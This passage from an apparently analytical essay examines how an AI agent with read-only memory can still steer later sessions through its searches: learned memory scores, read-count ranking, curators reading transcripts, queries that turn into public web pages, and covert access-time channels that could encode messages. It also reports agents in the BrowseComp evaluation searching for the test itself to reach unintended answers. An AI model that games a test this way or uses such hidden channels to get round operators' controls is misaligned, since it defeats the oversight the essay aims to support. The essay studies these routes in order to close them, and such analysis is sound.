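Scoring every session separately may still not be enough. Suppose a company runs several versions of its agent for a month, each with its own users and store, and keeps the version with the highest success rate. A version whose searches happen to improve its own later results has an advantage, even though no individual training step rewarded that. This is a slow, manual form of population-based training. Its effect would probably be weak, since Krueger and colleagues found that failures became more common with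 larger populations and more frequent replacement, and a company might compare only a small number of versions a few times a year.

The equivalent of context swapping would be moving the versions between stores after each session, so that each starts from the groundwork laid by the others. The recommender result is a reason for caution, because stores with different users would drift apart much as the simulations did.

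Some developers reward effects across tasks on purpose. In Liao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemQ*, an agent writes a new memory after each task, and a program records which older memories it had retrieved at the time. When the new memory later helps with another task, the older ones receive part of the credit. The adjustment to a retrieved memory m is proportional to

δ = R + γQ(m_new) − Q(m)

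R is the reward for the current task, Q is a memory's learned score, m_new is the memory the agent has just written, and γ controls how much m_new's score counts. The program also passes the adjustment, δ, back to the older memories that m descends from, multiplying it by γλ for each generation, where λ is a second setting between 0 and 1. On a set of data-science tasks, the researchers used γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, so a memory two generations back receives 0.45², or about 20%, of δ.

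Setting γ to zero leaves only the current task's reward, and this lowered the success rate on three sets of new tasks by 2.4 to 5.7 points. Keeping γ but setting λ to zero, so that nothing passes back to earlier generations, lowered it by 4.4 to 8.6 points. The largest drop in each case came from a set of only 35 coding problems, where 5.7 points is two problems and 8.6 is three. But the success rate fell on all three sets in both cases, which suggests that developers who want better performance have a reason to let credit pass from one task to the next.

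If the store is read-only, the agent writes no new memory, so this particular chain never starts. It could start if another program saved the agent's outputs into the store and the trainer kept the same records.

### Training the selection and freezing the model

Several research groups have trained only the choice of memories and kept the language model's weights fixed. Their results give some idea of how much selection alone can change behaviour, although most of the experiments also changed what was in the store.

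In MemRL, whose scoring rule counts only the immediate reward, Zhang and colleagues set α, the size of each adjustment, to 0.3. If a memory's score starts at zero and the memory contributes to three successes in a row, each with a reward of 1, its score rises to 0.3, then 0.51, then about 0.66. To choose memories for a new task, the program first discards those that aren't similar enough to the task. It then ranks the closest remaining ones by similarity and learned score, which it puts on the same scale and weights equally. Equal weights worked best of the five weightings the researchers tried.

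MemRL gives every memory in the context the same reward, so its scores don't show which ones helped. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest Shapley values as a possible solution. They also warn that if the program that checks answers accepts a wrong one, the memories used to produce it gain high scores and spread the mistake.

The researchers let the memory banks grow on one set of tasks, then froze them and tested the systems on new tasks. The table gives the success rates. "Similarity" is ordinary retrieval by embedding, and MemP is a system that stores step-by-step procedures but doesn't learn a score for each one.

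| Tasks | No memory | Similarity | MemP | MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 48.5% | 47.9% | 49.4% | 50.8% |
| Using an operating system | 67.3% | 71.3% | 72.0% | 74.6% |
| Using a database | 84.1% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| Simulated household chores | 83.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% | 97.9% |
| Average | 70.9% | 76.5% | 76.6% | 79.4% |

On average, MemRL did 2.9 points better than similarity retrieval, but this gap doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because each system built its own memory bank. MemRL stores summaries of past attempts. Liao and colleagues, who reran these methods with MemRL's code, explain that the similarity system stores the raw record of each attempt. MemP is a closer comparison because it also stores distilled procedures, but it built its bank from its own attempts, not MemRL's.

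MemRL's advantage also held up poorly in those later tests, which several of its developers helped run. Across five sets of tasks, MemQ averaged 56.2%, MemP 53.7%, MemRL 53.2% and similarity retrieval 51.4%. Four of the sets are not in the table, and the fifth comes from the same operating-system benchmark.

Liao and colleagues also varied the weight that MemQ gives to learned scores. Of the 35 coding problems, the agent solved 15 when it ranked memories by similarity alone, 16 when it ranked them by learned scores alone, and 18 with the best mixture (60% similarity and 40% learned score). On about 100 tasks that involve calling software functions, similarity alone reached 56.8% and learned scores alone 59.4%, while the four mixtures ranged from 60.1% to 63.7% with no clear trend across the weights. Mixing the two seems to help a little. But the agent used each weighting while its memory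 bank was growing, so the weighting affected which attempts it made and which memories it saved, as well as which ones it retrieved later.

The learned scores predict success. On office-automation tasks, the success rate was 16.7% when the top memory's score was in the lowest range and 91.5% when that score was between 0.7 and 0.8. This is weaker evidence of good selection than it looks, because a memory retrieved mostly for easy tasks will get a high score whether or not it helps.

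Memento shows a smaller effect. Its retrieval policy learns to predict whether a past case will lead to success. In theory, the value it gives a case includes rewards that may follow in later situations, but Zhou and colleagues trained it only on the success of the current task. After five rounds on a set of research questions, the system scored 84.5% with no case memory, 84.9% with similarity retrieval and 85.4% with learned retrieval. The version without case memory improved by 5.8 points over the five rounds, so memory can't explain most of the improvement in the others.

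The cleanest test is from Liang and colleagues, who kept the store and the language model fixed and changed only the retrieval. They used MemSyco-Bench, the benchmark on which remembered opinions had distorted models' answers. Compared with each memory system's own retrieval, trained selection raised accuracy from 41.7% to 66.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 44.4% to 68.8% for Qwen3-8B. These figures are averages over five memory stores on the three kinds of task that test when a model should use a memory.

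Gains of about 24 points with the same memories and weights show that selection can matter a great deal. Part of the gain comes from learning when to retrieve nothing, which the training allowed. Selection also matters more than usual on this benchmark because many of the stored memories are misleading. A poor choice probably does less damage in Memento's store of past cases.

In all these systems, a separate component picked stored items directly. A language model that has to choose them through a query would have less control with most retrievers, so the 24 points may overstate what it could achieve by wording its searches well.

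*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) reports an even larger effect, but it measured something different. It tested a model that had to move a simulated robot arm close to a cube. The model's memory was a read-only collection of lessons, which an earlier system had written after each of its own attempts. At the start of a new attempt, a fixed rule retrieved the lessons from the most similar situations, judged by the camera image and the state of the arm.

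With the same weights, the model succeeded in 15 of 100 attempts without the lessons and 49 of 100 with them, though Tu labels this comparison exploratory. His main comparison was between those 49 successes and the 26 of a model whose training examples had included the gist of the lessons. He had pre-registered it, meaning he wrote it down before training began so that he couldn't choose it to suit the results. Including the gist had added only one point over training on the actions alone. On a harder task, retrieval added 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.5 to 16.4, so the true effect could be zero.

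These results show how strongly retrieved text can change what a model does while its weights stay the same. But they compare having the lessons with not having them, and the retrieval rule never varied. The most striking MemRL result has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B a memory bank that a stronger model had built while working through a difficult exam, and its score on that exam rose from 15.0% to 53.1%. The bank could contain worked solutions to the exam questions themselves, and almost any sensible way of choosing among them would have helped.

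## How reading can change later sessions

If a session ends and nothing records what the model searched for or opened, the next session starts with an empty context, the same store and the same retriever. The earlier choice of queries can't affect the next session through the store, because neither M nor μ in the formula from *Memento* has changed.

Real systems often record a model's queries even when its memory is read-only. The event log in Claude Managed Agents is one example. A record has no effect by itself, so any influence on later sessions depends on who uses it and what they change.

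### Deleting what goes unused

GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, has a feature called Copilot Memory that saves facts about a code repository with citations to the supporting code. GitHub automatically deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days. The timer may reset whenever Copilot checks an entry against the current code and uses it. If two entries are saved on the same day and Copilot uses only one of them, on day 20, GitHub deletes the unused one on day 28, while the other may last until day 48.

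Copilot's memory store isn't read-only, because Copilot also writes to it. But a company could apply the same rule to a store that its agents can only read. An agent with no permission to delete items could then cause one to be deleted by never using it.

Use can also bring a memory back into view. In a blog post about building the system, GitHub explained that each new session began with the repository's most recent memories already in the prompt. If an agent found a memory accurate and useful, its instructions encouraged it to store the memory again, which refreshed the date. A memory that one session used could therefore enter the next session's context without any query. (Storing it again is a write, so with a read-only store another program would have to update the date.)

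GitHub tested the system by planting false memories with bad citations, and its agents consistently caught them. The check protects against false entries, but a true and important fact can still expire if no agent needs it for a month.

How much this matters depends on what else the store contains. Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, gave an agent simulated household tasks and a memory bank with room for 50 past attempts. When the bank was full, a program deleted the memories with the lowest scores, which depended partly on how often and how recently the agent had retrieved them. Over two streams of 100 tasks each, the agent averaged 97.5 successes per stream with this rule, 96 when the program deleted the oldest memory instead, and 86 with no memory. The difference between the two deletion rules could easily be due to chance.

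Reddy then added three failed attempts to the bank for every real one. The share of relevant memories among the top five results fell from 15.8% to 3.8% under the oldest-first rule, but only from 16.9% to 16.6% under a tuned version of the scoring rule. The agent still completed 94 of 100 tasks under the oldest-first rule and 97 under the tuned one, so the choice of rule affected which memories it retrieved much more than how many tasks it completed. The scores also took account of success and redundancy, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of use. Household tasks resemble one another, so losing one memory of putting a mug in a cupboard does little harm when others remain, but losing the only record of a missed delivery could do much more.

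### One extra read

Some systems keep every item but rank recently retrieved ones higher. The best-known example is *Generative Agents* (2023), a simulated village whose characters a language model controlled. When a character needed to recall something, a program scored each of its memories:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of simulated hours since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is the language model's rating of the memory from 1 to 10, made when the program saved it. Relevance is the similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the query. The program rescales each score so that the lowest value in the list becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds the three with equal weight. Retrieving a memory resets its h to zero, which raises its score next time.

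The same rule applies to the earlier example of a store with a delivery log, an email about the same missed deliveries and a favourable review, plus a canteen menu. The retriever returns the top two items. The last two columns show the scores for a neutral question about the supplier. The final column differs only in assuming that an earlier session had searched for praise and retrieved the review an hour before.

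| Item | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Similarity to query | Score | Score after the extra read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery log | 24 | 8 | 0.70 | 2.80 | 2.61 |
| Email | 168 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.92 | 1.57 |
| Review | 336 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Canteen menu | 72 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

After the extra read, the model sees the log and the review instead of the log and the email. In the earlier example, that difference raised the rate at which the model recommended the supplier from 10% to 25%. One search in one session can therefore raise the rate in another by 15 points without changing the text of the store. The email's score fell even though nobody touched it, because it replaced the review as the stalest item in the list.

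The change also sustains itself, because whichever item is retrieved first tends to keep being retrieved. If a third session asks the same question a day later, the review scores 2.50 and the email 1.57, because the second session refreshed the review and not the email. Without the extra read, the second session would have refreshed the email, which would now score 2.57 against the review's 1.50. *MEMOIR* (2026), a memory system in which successful use also makes an item easier to retrieve, counters this tendency with a bonus for rarely retrieved items.

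It's unclear how many current systems work this way. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use the scoring scheme from *Generative Agents*. But in *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026), Orogat compared five families of newer memory systems and found that none changes its state when it retrieves something. Both could be right if most systems that copied the scheme count the hours since an item was saved, which reading doesn't affect.

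Orogat regards the lack of updates as a defect. A system that deletes entries by age will eventually delete a project deadline, even if a user asks about it every week. In Orogat's proposed design, every read protects the item from being phased out. This would probably make memory more useful, but the model's reading would also help determine which items are kept.

At least one recent system, the personal-assistant memory described in *MemX* (Sun, 2026), does update on every search. An item's total score includes its similarity, weighted 0.45, and its recency, weighted 0.25. The recency score starts at 1 and halves for every 30 days since the item was last retrieved. Retrieving an item that was last retrieved 30 days ago therefore adds 0.125 to its total, as much as raising its similarity score by 0.28. The system also counts retrievals, but the count has almost no effect; going from two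 to three adds about 0.001.

MemX updates these figures for every item that a search returns, whether or not anyone opens it. Opening an item directly doesn't affect its rank. Sun gives an example of two memories that are equally similar to the query and equally important. The first last came up in a search 15 days ago, though someone opened it yesterday. The second came up in a search yesterday, though nobody has opened it for 30 days. The second ranks higher, 0.656 to 0.577. If the system tracked openings instead, the first would rank higher, 0.659 to 0.527. So a model can raise an item's rank in MemX by running a search that returns it, without opening it. Sun's benchmarks used new memories with no history, so they don't show how much this changes results in practice.

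### Measuring the effect of past searches

Hu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents*, did measure how far access history can move the results when the stored text stays fixed. Their system works in the opposite direction. Each appearance in the results can lower an item's later score, because an item that comes up for every query may be crowding out more useful ones. In the simplest version, the program multiplies an item's score by

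1 − 0.5 × n / (n + 3)

where n is the number of past appearances. Three appearances cost an item a quarter of its score, and no number of appearances can cost it more than half.

The researchers used 1,527 questions about long conversations and a retriever that matches words. With no access history, the top ten results held 51.9% of the passages needed to answer the questions. They then set the number of past appearances by hand. Giving the competing passages 32 past appearances each raised the figure to 57.3%, and giving the needed passages the same history lowered it to 22.1%. Changing the access history alone moved the figure across a range of 35 percentage points.

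This is an extreme case, because the researchers knew which passages were needed and set the counts accordingly. When the counts built up from the questions themselves, they raised the figure by only 1.5 points, since needed and competing passages both accumulated appearances. What a model would read changed more than this small gain suggests. For the last 386 questions, Hu and colleagues compared counts frozen beforehand with counts that kept updating. The two top-ten lists differed for 306 questions, but the share of needed passages changed for only four.

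The researchers also tested whether a history built by one type of question suits another. They had each type build its own counts over the same conversations, then swapped the counts between types. Search results were 2.2 points better when questions used their own type's counts than when they used another type's (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.9). When the researchers split the questions into two groups by alternating between them, rather than by type, the difference was 0.5 points and could easily have been zero. So two teams that use identical stores for different work can end up with noticeably different search results.

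A model could bury an item in this system by searching for it several times, whereas the same searches in MemX would promote it. To choose between these effects, the model would need to have information about which kind of system it was using, or find out by trial and error.

Feng, Ding and Fan (2026) ran the closest experiment to a read-only store in *The Retriever Should Remember*. They built each store in advance and left it unchanged while an agent answered questions about it. For the first ten questions, a language model scored all 200 candidate memories for relevance, and the program saved the scores. From the 41st question on, the language model scored only 35 candidates, and the program estimated scores for the other 165 from patterns in the saved scores. The estimate includes a general term for each memory, so a memory's relevance to earlier questions raises its estimated score on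 later ones.

This method improved the accuracy of the agent's answers by up to 6.62% over ordinary similarity retrieval. Feng and colleagues always asked the questions in the same order, so their results don't show how much the later rankings depended on the earlier questions. Still, developers have good reason to keep this kind of record, since it saves money and improves answers.

### Curators that read transcripts

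A curator, the person or program that decides what the store keeps, can use much richer records than counts. In May 2026, Anthropic launched a feature of Claude Managed Agents called dreaming. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a dream as a job in which Claude reads a memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, then produces a new store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new insights added. The original store never changes, but developers can attach the new one to later sessions instead.

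Suppose an agent with read-only access searches five times for complaints about suppliers, and the transcript records those searches. A dream that reads the transcript might add a note telling agents to check for complaints before recommending any supplier, and the next agent would find that note in its memory. The first agent's searches would then have influenced the next agent, even though the read-only setting worked as intended and the first agent wrote nothing to the store.

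Dreaming is likely to detect habits of this kind, because Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) lists "workflows that agents converge on" among the patterns that dreaming looks for. Developers can let it update memory automatically or review the changes first. Anthropic also reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, which makes legal software. That suggests a curator can have a large effect, but Anthropic gives no starting rate, and the improvement could have come more from what the agents wrote in their sessions than from what they searched for.

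A transcript also preserves the wording of each query, which can carry far more information than the choice of items it returns. If a curator reads the transcript and shapes the next store, the model can influence what goes into that store through the wording of its queries.

### Transcripts as training data

A developer can also train a later model on transcripts. Training changes the model's weights, so it can affect the queries the model writes and how it responds to the results, whichever store it uses. Deleting or restoring the original store would not undo the change.

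Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 states that the model was trained partly on data from users who had agreed to this use. It doesn't specify whether that data included the model's searches. Any one session would be a tiny part of the total, and Anthropic filters the data and removes duplicates, so a single query is unlikely to have a noticeable effect.

A habit that recurs in thousands of sessions could spread to a later model that learns from their transcripts. For example, if a model usually searches for whatever name the user suggests, the later model could learn to do the same. This would be a slow version of the process that Krueger and colleagues studied, in which a learner changes its own future inputs.

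### Searches that became web pages

A search sent outside the developer's own systems can leave traces that the developer doesn't control. Anthropic described a case in a March 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6's performance on BrowseComp, a test with 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Some shopping sites automatically create a page for each visitor's search, and the page stays online where search engines can find it. Queries from agents working on the test had become pages like these, which later agents working on the same questions could come across.

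Even when these pages don't contain the answer, the query in a page's address can reveal what an earlier agent guessed or how it broke the question down. One agent worked out that several AI agents had searched for the same puzzle before, leaving "cached query trails on commercial websites".

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that some runs also searched for the test itself. Anthropic flagged unintended solutions to 3 questions (0.24%) with a single agent and 11 (0.87%) with multiple agents. Those figures don't measure how often agents found or used the query pages.

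The agents had no permission to edit the shopping sites, but the sites' software turned the agents' searches into text that others could read. The same thing could happen to an agent with read-only memory if it can also search the web. It might read a private note about a supplier, then put part of that note into a search on a site that publishes queries.

The process resembles the way ants coordinate by leaving pheromone trails that other ants follow and strengthen. Biologists call this stigmergy, meaning coordination through traces left in a shared environment. On this reading, the query pages are a trail that each agent extends and later agents might follow. Agents working on the same question tend to write similar queries, so the pages would collect where later agents were likely to look.

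But nobody has shown that the agents coordinated. The agent that recognized the pages dismissed them as false matches. Similar behaviour in separate sessions wouldn't be enough to show coordination, just as it wasn't with Grok's searches for Musk's views. A better test would hide the query pages from half of the runs and compare how the two halves searched. The pages could still become more of a problem over time, since each run can add more.

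### An old problem in computer security

A program can sometimes send a message with only permission to read. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how to stop a program from leaking the data that a user gives it, and one of the leaks he described works this way. Some systems don't let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. On such a system, the leaking program can open a file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. A second program can check whether the file is open by trying to write to it.

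File access times are a simpler example. Unix systems traditionally record when a program last read each file, and other programs can look up that time. A program that can read a file but not change it can still cause the system to update the file's access time. Administrators can turn these updates off, and mounting the whole file system as read-only normally prevents them too. Many Linux systems now update the time only occasionally, so the record is less precise.

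In a store of 10,000 files with visible and precise access times, a model could encode a 59.5-bit message through its choice of which five files to open. Such a message is unnecessary within a session, but it could be the only one that reaches a later session. The later model would have to check the access times and interpret them correctly, and none of the research on these memory systems reports a model doing that.

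Lampson was concerned with programs that leak information on purpose, but the extra read of the supplier's review affects the next session whether or not the model intended it to. Removing the record prevents both intended and unintended effects, so an operator doesn't have to work out the model's intentions first.

### What has to be switched off

To keep reads from leaving a trace in the store, an operator has to stop it from recording access times, retrieval counts and relevance scores, and from deleting items that go unused. Ranking by creation date can stay, because reading an item doesn't change that date. It may be easier to reset the store, its search index and all its counters from the same saved copy before each session than to find and disable each of these records.

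The operator also has to keep transcripts and search logs away from curators and training runs, and stop the agent from sending queries to services that store or publish them. An agent that needs the web could search a saved copy instead. The agent's answers are harder to deal with because they depend on what it read, and a user can paste one into a later session.

Developers rely on the logs to find out when a model has been searching for only one side of a question, so switching them off altogether would be a mistake. A reasonable compromise is to keep them where people can inspect them but later agents, curators and training runs can't. Someone who reads the logs may still change the store, and the model's reading would then have influenced later sessions through that person.

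An operator can test whether searches affect the store by running two sessions from the same saved copy, one full of one-sided searches and one with no searches, and then sending the retriever the same queries after each. If the retriever normally gives the same results for the same query, any difference between the two sets of results means that some record of the searches survived. The test won't detect records outside the store, such as a page on a shopping site or a transcript saved in a training set.

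## Retrieval by a fixed rule

An operator can prevent a model from steering its own context through the queries it writes by not letting it write them. Under fixed retrieval, a program writes the query and fetches items by a rule that the model cannot change. For example, the program might embed the user's message, find the five closest items in the store and place them in the context before the model responds. But many automatic rules search with text that the model wrote earlier, so the model can still affect the results.

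### A test for closure

Editing something the model wrote in a recorded conversation and rerunning the retriever tests whether a rule allows this kind of influence. Everything from outside the model, including the user's messages, the store and the date, must stay the same. If the results change, the model's output affects retrieval, and the rule prevents this influence only if no possible edit would change them.

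The formula from *Memento* makes this exact. Split the situation s into u, everything that came from outside, and a, everything the model has produced so far. The rule is closed if

μ(m|u,a,M) = μ(m|u,a′,M)

for every item m in the store M and every pair of outputs a and a′.

A single changed result shows that a rule is open, but an engineer has to read the program to prove that a rule is closed, because an untested edit might still change the result. No edit can change the result if the code that builds the query never reads the model's text and nothing the model does alters the retriever's records. When a language model rewrites the query, the wording may vary from run to run, so the tester also needs to replay the unedited conversation several times for comparison.

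In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the same kind of edit on a model's answers, without retrieval. They replayed simulated users' messages and replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations, this raised the final score by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then took 237 conversations in which the model had done badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, though with about six tries per conversation, some would have improved by chance. So even if a model can't influence itself through retrieval, its earlier words remain in the context and can affect what it does next.

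### Which designs pass

The table applies the test to nine designs.

| What the program searches with | Closed to the model's text? | What can still change the results during a session |
|---|---|---|
| The user's first message | Yes | Nothing |
| The user's latest message | Yes | The user's reaction to the model's answers |
| All the user's messages | Yes | The user's reaction to the model's answers |
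| The whole conversation | No | Any word the model writes |
| A query that a model rewrites | No | The rewriting, and any earlier answers it draws on |
| The model's internal state | No | Any word the model writes, and how the model processes it |
| Chunks of text, through a frozen encoder | No, once a chunk contains the model's words | The model's wording |
| Several queries, all written before anything is read | No, if the model writes them | The wording of the queries, but no reaction to the results |
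| Nothing, because the program loads the whole store | Yes | Nothing |

A search that uses the user's first message as its query is closed because the message exists before the model has written anything. This works well for a single question, but the results become less relevant as a conversation continues. In *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), people held 110 conversations with a live search system. The conversations averaged 7.7 questions and drew on an average of 16.9 different passages. A single search at the start would have had to find all of those passages before the user had asked most of the questions.

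Searching again with each new message solves that problem, but follow-up questions often make poor queries. In one of Katsis and colleagues' examples, a user asks who runs Apple and then types "its address?" Adding the user's earlier messages to the query supplies the company's name and keeps the rule closed.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) compared the two rules in 1.5 million simulated conversations, with ten models and seven retrieval methods. When the user asked the full question at once, answers averaged 43.6 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer. When the user revealed the question piece by piece, the average fell to 38.5 if the program searched with all the user's messages and 36.5 if it searched with only the latest. The query may not have caused most of that loss, because models without any retrieval also lost 17% of their score. The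 2-point gap between the rules better measures the effect of the choice of query. With the word-matching method BM25, searching with only the latest message worked better than searching with all of them.

When the query includes the whole conversation, the model's own words help determine the results. Katsis and colleagues found that searching with the whole conversation consistently did worse than using the latest message, and that the retriever often returned the same passages over and over. A likely reason is that an answer repeats the wording of the passages it came from, so those passages match the next query too. The model's answers would then keep bringing back its first results, even though it wrote no queries. *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA* (2026) reports that searching with the whole conversation helps when the topic stays the same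 and hurts when it changes.

Many systems instead have a language model rewrite the latest message as a complete question, such as "What is the address of Apple Inc?" In Katsis and colleagues' tests, rewriting raised the share of relevant passages in the top five from 49% to 52% with the best retriever and from 30% to 37% with one that used embeddings. But the rewriter normally reads the model's earlier answers. If the answer about Apple had also mentioned a second company, "its address?" might have become a search for that company. In these systems a model therefore still writes the query, even if a different model answers the user. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a compromise that joins the rewrite to the user's own message. This improved results and keeps the user's words in every query.

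Two older designs have no written query at all. In kNN-LM, which Khandelwal and colleagues described in *Generalization through Memorization* (2020), the query is the list of numbers that the model computes internally from the text so far. The store pairs such internal states with the word that came next in some earlier text. At each step, the program finds the stored states closest to the current one and blends their next words with the model's own prediction:

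p(y|x) = λ p_kNN(y|x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y|x)

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible next word, and λ sets how much weight the retrieved words get. Changing an earlier word changes the internal state, so the rule is open. The state is also harder to inspect than a written query, because two models that read the same text will compute different states. However, Khandelwal and colleagues added the store to a model they had already trained, so training never rewarded the model for what its states retrieved.

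RETRO, a system that Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2022, searches with text instead. It divides the text into chunks of 64 tokens, and a separate encoder turns each chunk into an embedding. The passages closest to one chunk then help the model write the next. Once a chunk contains words the model wrote, the model can influence the search. But the encoder is frozen, so training the model can't change how a given chunk is encoded. The model can affect the results only through its wording, which anyone can read.

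A program can also require all the queries before it shows any results. If the model writes them, editing them changes what is retrieved, so the design fails the test. It does prevent results from influencing later queries, so a misleading first result can't misdirect later searches, but the queries can still be one-sided.

Loading the whole store removes selection at the retrieval stage, but it works only for small stores and can make the model less accurate. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a 30-billion-parameter model questions about long conversation histories. It answered 22.2% correctly with the history loaded and 78.0% when a fixed embedding search supplied ten messages. The program dropped the oldest text from histories longer than 100,000 tokens, so some of the answers may have been missing. A stronger model might also do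 better with everything loaded. When Xiao and Yu supplied all the evidence in full, its order had a detectable effect on only one model in ten. Even when the whole store is loaded, the model determines which items its answer depends on.

A closed rule can also return the model's own words if the store holds past conversations. Zhou and colleagues left these out by indexing only the users' messages. Across 64 combinations of retriever and context size, this did better on average than indexing everything. An operator may therefore be able to exclude the model's earlier answers with little loss in performance, although a few questions ask about something the model said.

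### A conversation in three turns

Suppose a program uses only the user's latest message as its search query, and a manager asks whether a supplier is reliable. The program retrieves the delivery log, the email about missed deliveries and the favourable review. The model could reasonably emphasise either the missed deliveries or the review. The table shows how the conversation might continue in each case.

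| Turn | After an answer about missed deliveries | After an answer about the good review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Is this supplier reliable?" retrieves the log, email and review | The same question retrieves the same items |
| 2 | "What does the contract say about late deliveries?" retrieves the penalty clause | "When does their contract run out?" retrieves the renewal terms |
| 3 | "Have we ever claimed that penalty?" retrieves a record of an old dispute | "What did we pay them last year?" retrieves the invoices |

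By the third turn, the two contexts share only the first three items, even though the program never used the model's words as search terms.

The rule still passes the closure test. If a tester replaces the first answer in the conversation about missed deliveries with praise, the recorded second message is still about late deliveries, so the rule still retrieves the penalty clause. A live manager who had read praise would probably have asked something else. Li, Li and colleagues note that their replays leave out this kind of adaptation by the user, and the closure test does too, because it also reuses recorded messages.

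Measuring the influence that passes through the user would require giving people different first answers at random and comparing what the program retrieves afterwards. If 60% of managers ask about late deliveries after the critical answer and 10% after the favourable one, the choice of answer changes the chance of retrieving the penalty clause by 50 percentage points. A model with its own search tool could retrieve the clause every time, without waiting for anyone to ask.

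Influence through the user is also less reliable. The manager reads the answer before deciding what to ask, and may react unexpectedly, for instance by asking for evidence in the supplier's favour. The model can't easily get a person to ask for an item that has no plausible connection to the conversation.

This difference shrinks if the model ends its answer with an offer, such as "Shall I check the penalty clause?", and the manager types "yes". A program that searches with the latest message searches for "yes" and finds nothing useful. But if a model rewrites the message first, the query becomes a request for the penalty clause, which the manager agreed to but the model that made the offer effectively chose.

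It's unclear how often users' messages depend on the model's answers in this way. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that 36.4% of later messages in real chats could stand alone. The model may still have influenced a message that can stand alone, like the question about late deliveries, which the model's answer prompted. In other cases the influence is obvious, as when one user asked for references and then complained, "The second one is not working."

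Huang and colleagues also tested whether models need their earlier answers. Replacing each answer with a one-sentence summary often gave responses at least as good as those with the full text. Replacing the answers with a placeholder lowered quality modestly. An operator could therefore remove much of the model's own text from its context as well as from the query, though the user would still have read the original answers.

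When a program searches with an agent's latest camera image, the agent's surroundings play the same role as the user. Holding every image constant would hide their influence, just as replaying recorded messages hides the user's reaction.

### Automatic insertion and search in current assistants

Commercial assistants use both fixed retrieval rules and searches by the model. In 2025, OpenAI's help pages described ChatGPT's saved memories as part of the context for every response, like custom instructions. Anthropic's help pages from late 2025 described two memory features in its Claude apps. One gave each new conversation a summary of past chats, which Claude updated about once a day. The other was a tool that let Claude search past chats. Among developer tools, GitHub's original Copilot Memory inserted recent memories automatically, whereas Claude Managed Agents leaves the search to the model.

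Memories that a program inserts before the model writes anything pass the closure test within that session. They may still depend on the model across sessions, because a summary of past chats can include the model's earlier answers. A search tool fails the test as soon as the model words a query, so an operator who wants closed retrieval has to disable the tool.

Some research systems start with a fixed search and then let the model search further. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), an agent retrieves the closest items by embedding and then judges whether they are enough. In a sample of 200 questions, it also used a keyword search for 23.5% and a search of linked items for 10%, so it judged the fixed search to be enough for at least 66.5%. This judgement also gives the model some control, since it could avoid further evidence by declaring that it had enough.

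### What a fixed rule costs

Letting a model direct the search usually improves the results, but how much depends on the task and the quality of the fixed search. Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, using the same embedding model for both. They used a 100-point score that rewards placing relevant documents near the top of a list of ten. With Claude Opus 4.5 directing the search, the score rose by 4.9 points on business documents and 12.5 points on questions that require reasoning, an average of 8.7. A mathematics problem, for example, may share few words with the theorem that solves it, so a search using the problem's text can easily miss the theorem.

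The model-driven searches that produced this improvement averaged 107 seconds and about 764,000 input tokens per query, while a fixed search took 0.67 seconds. When the weaker model gpt-oss-120b directed the searches, the gains over the same embedding search were only 2 to 3 points.

*AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap, partly because its baseline was weak. A single search put a correct document first for 8.4% of questions, while GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 43.5% and 49.6% when they could search repeatedly and open documents, using 2.6 times as many tokens. But the single search ran on a Microsoft system built for speed and scale. The best embedding search reached 27.8%, which reduces the advantage to between 16 and 22 points. Suresh and colleagues send simple questions to an ordinary fixed pipeline because it answers faster.

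Searching past conversations seems to benefit less from having a model direct the search. *MemRetriever* (2026) reports an answer score of 0.772 with a fixed embedding search, and 0.828 and 0.834 when Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-v4-Pro directed the search. The fixed search found all the necessary items in its top five for 84.0% of questions, about as often as the two models did (84.6% and 81.4%). So the better answers must have come mostly from something other than finding more of the evidence, perhaps from ranking it better.

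The surrounding software can matter as much as the search method. Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 116 questions about stored conversations. With the same kind of keyword search, it scored 93.1% in a custom program and 76.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The custom program inserted 15 search results before the model began, but it also tailored its instructions to each type of question, so the inserted results may not explain the difference.

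*Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the fairest comparisons of fixed and model-driven retrieval. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 5 and the same retriever. In the fixed version, a program turned each question into several queries and gave the model the top 15 passages. In the model-driven version, the model could search as many times as it chose and received five passages each time. On 120 questions about historical archives, the fixed version averaged 4.12 out of 5 and the model-driven version 4.21, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

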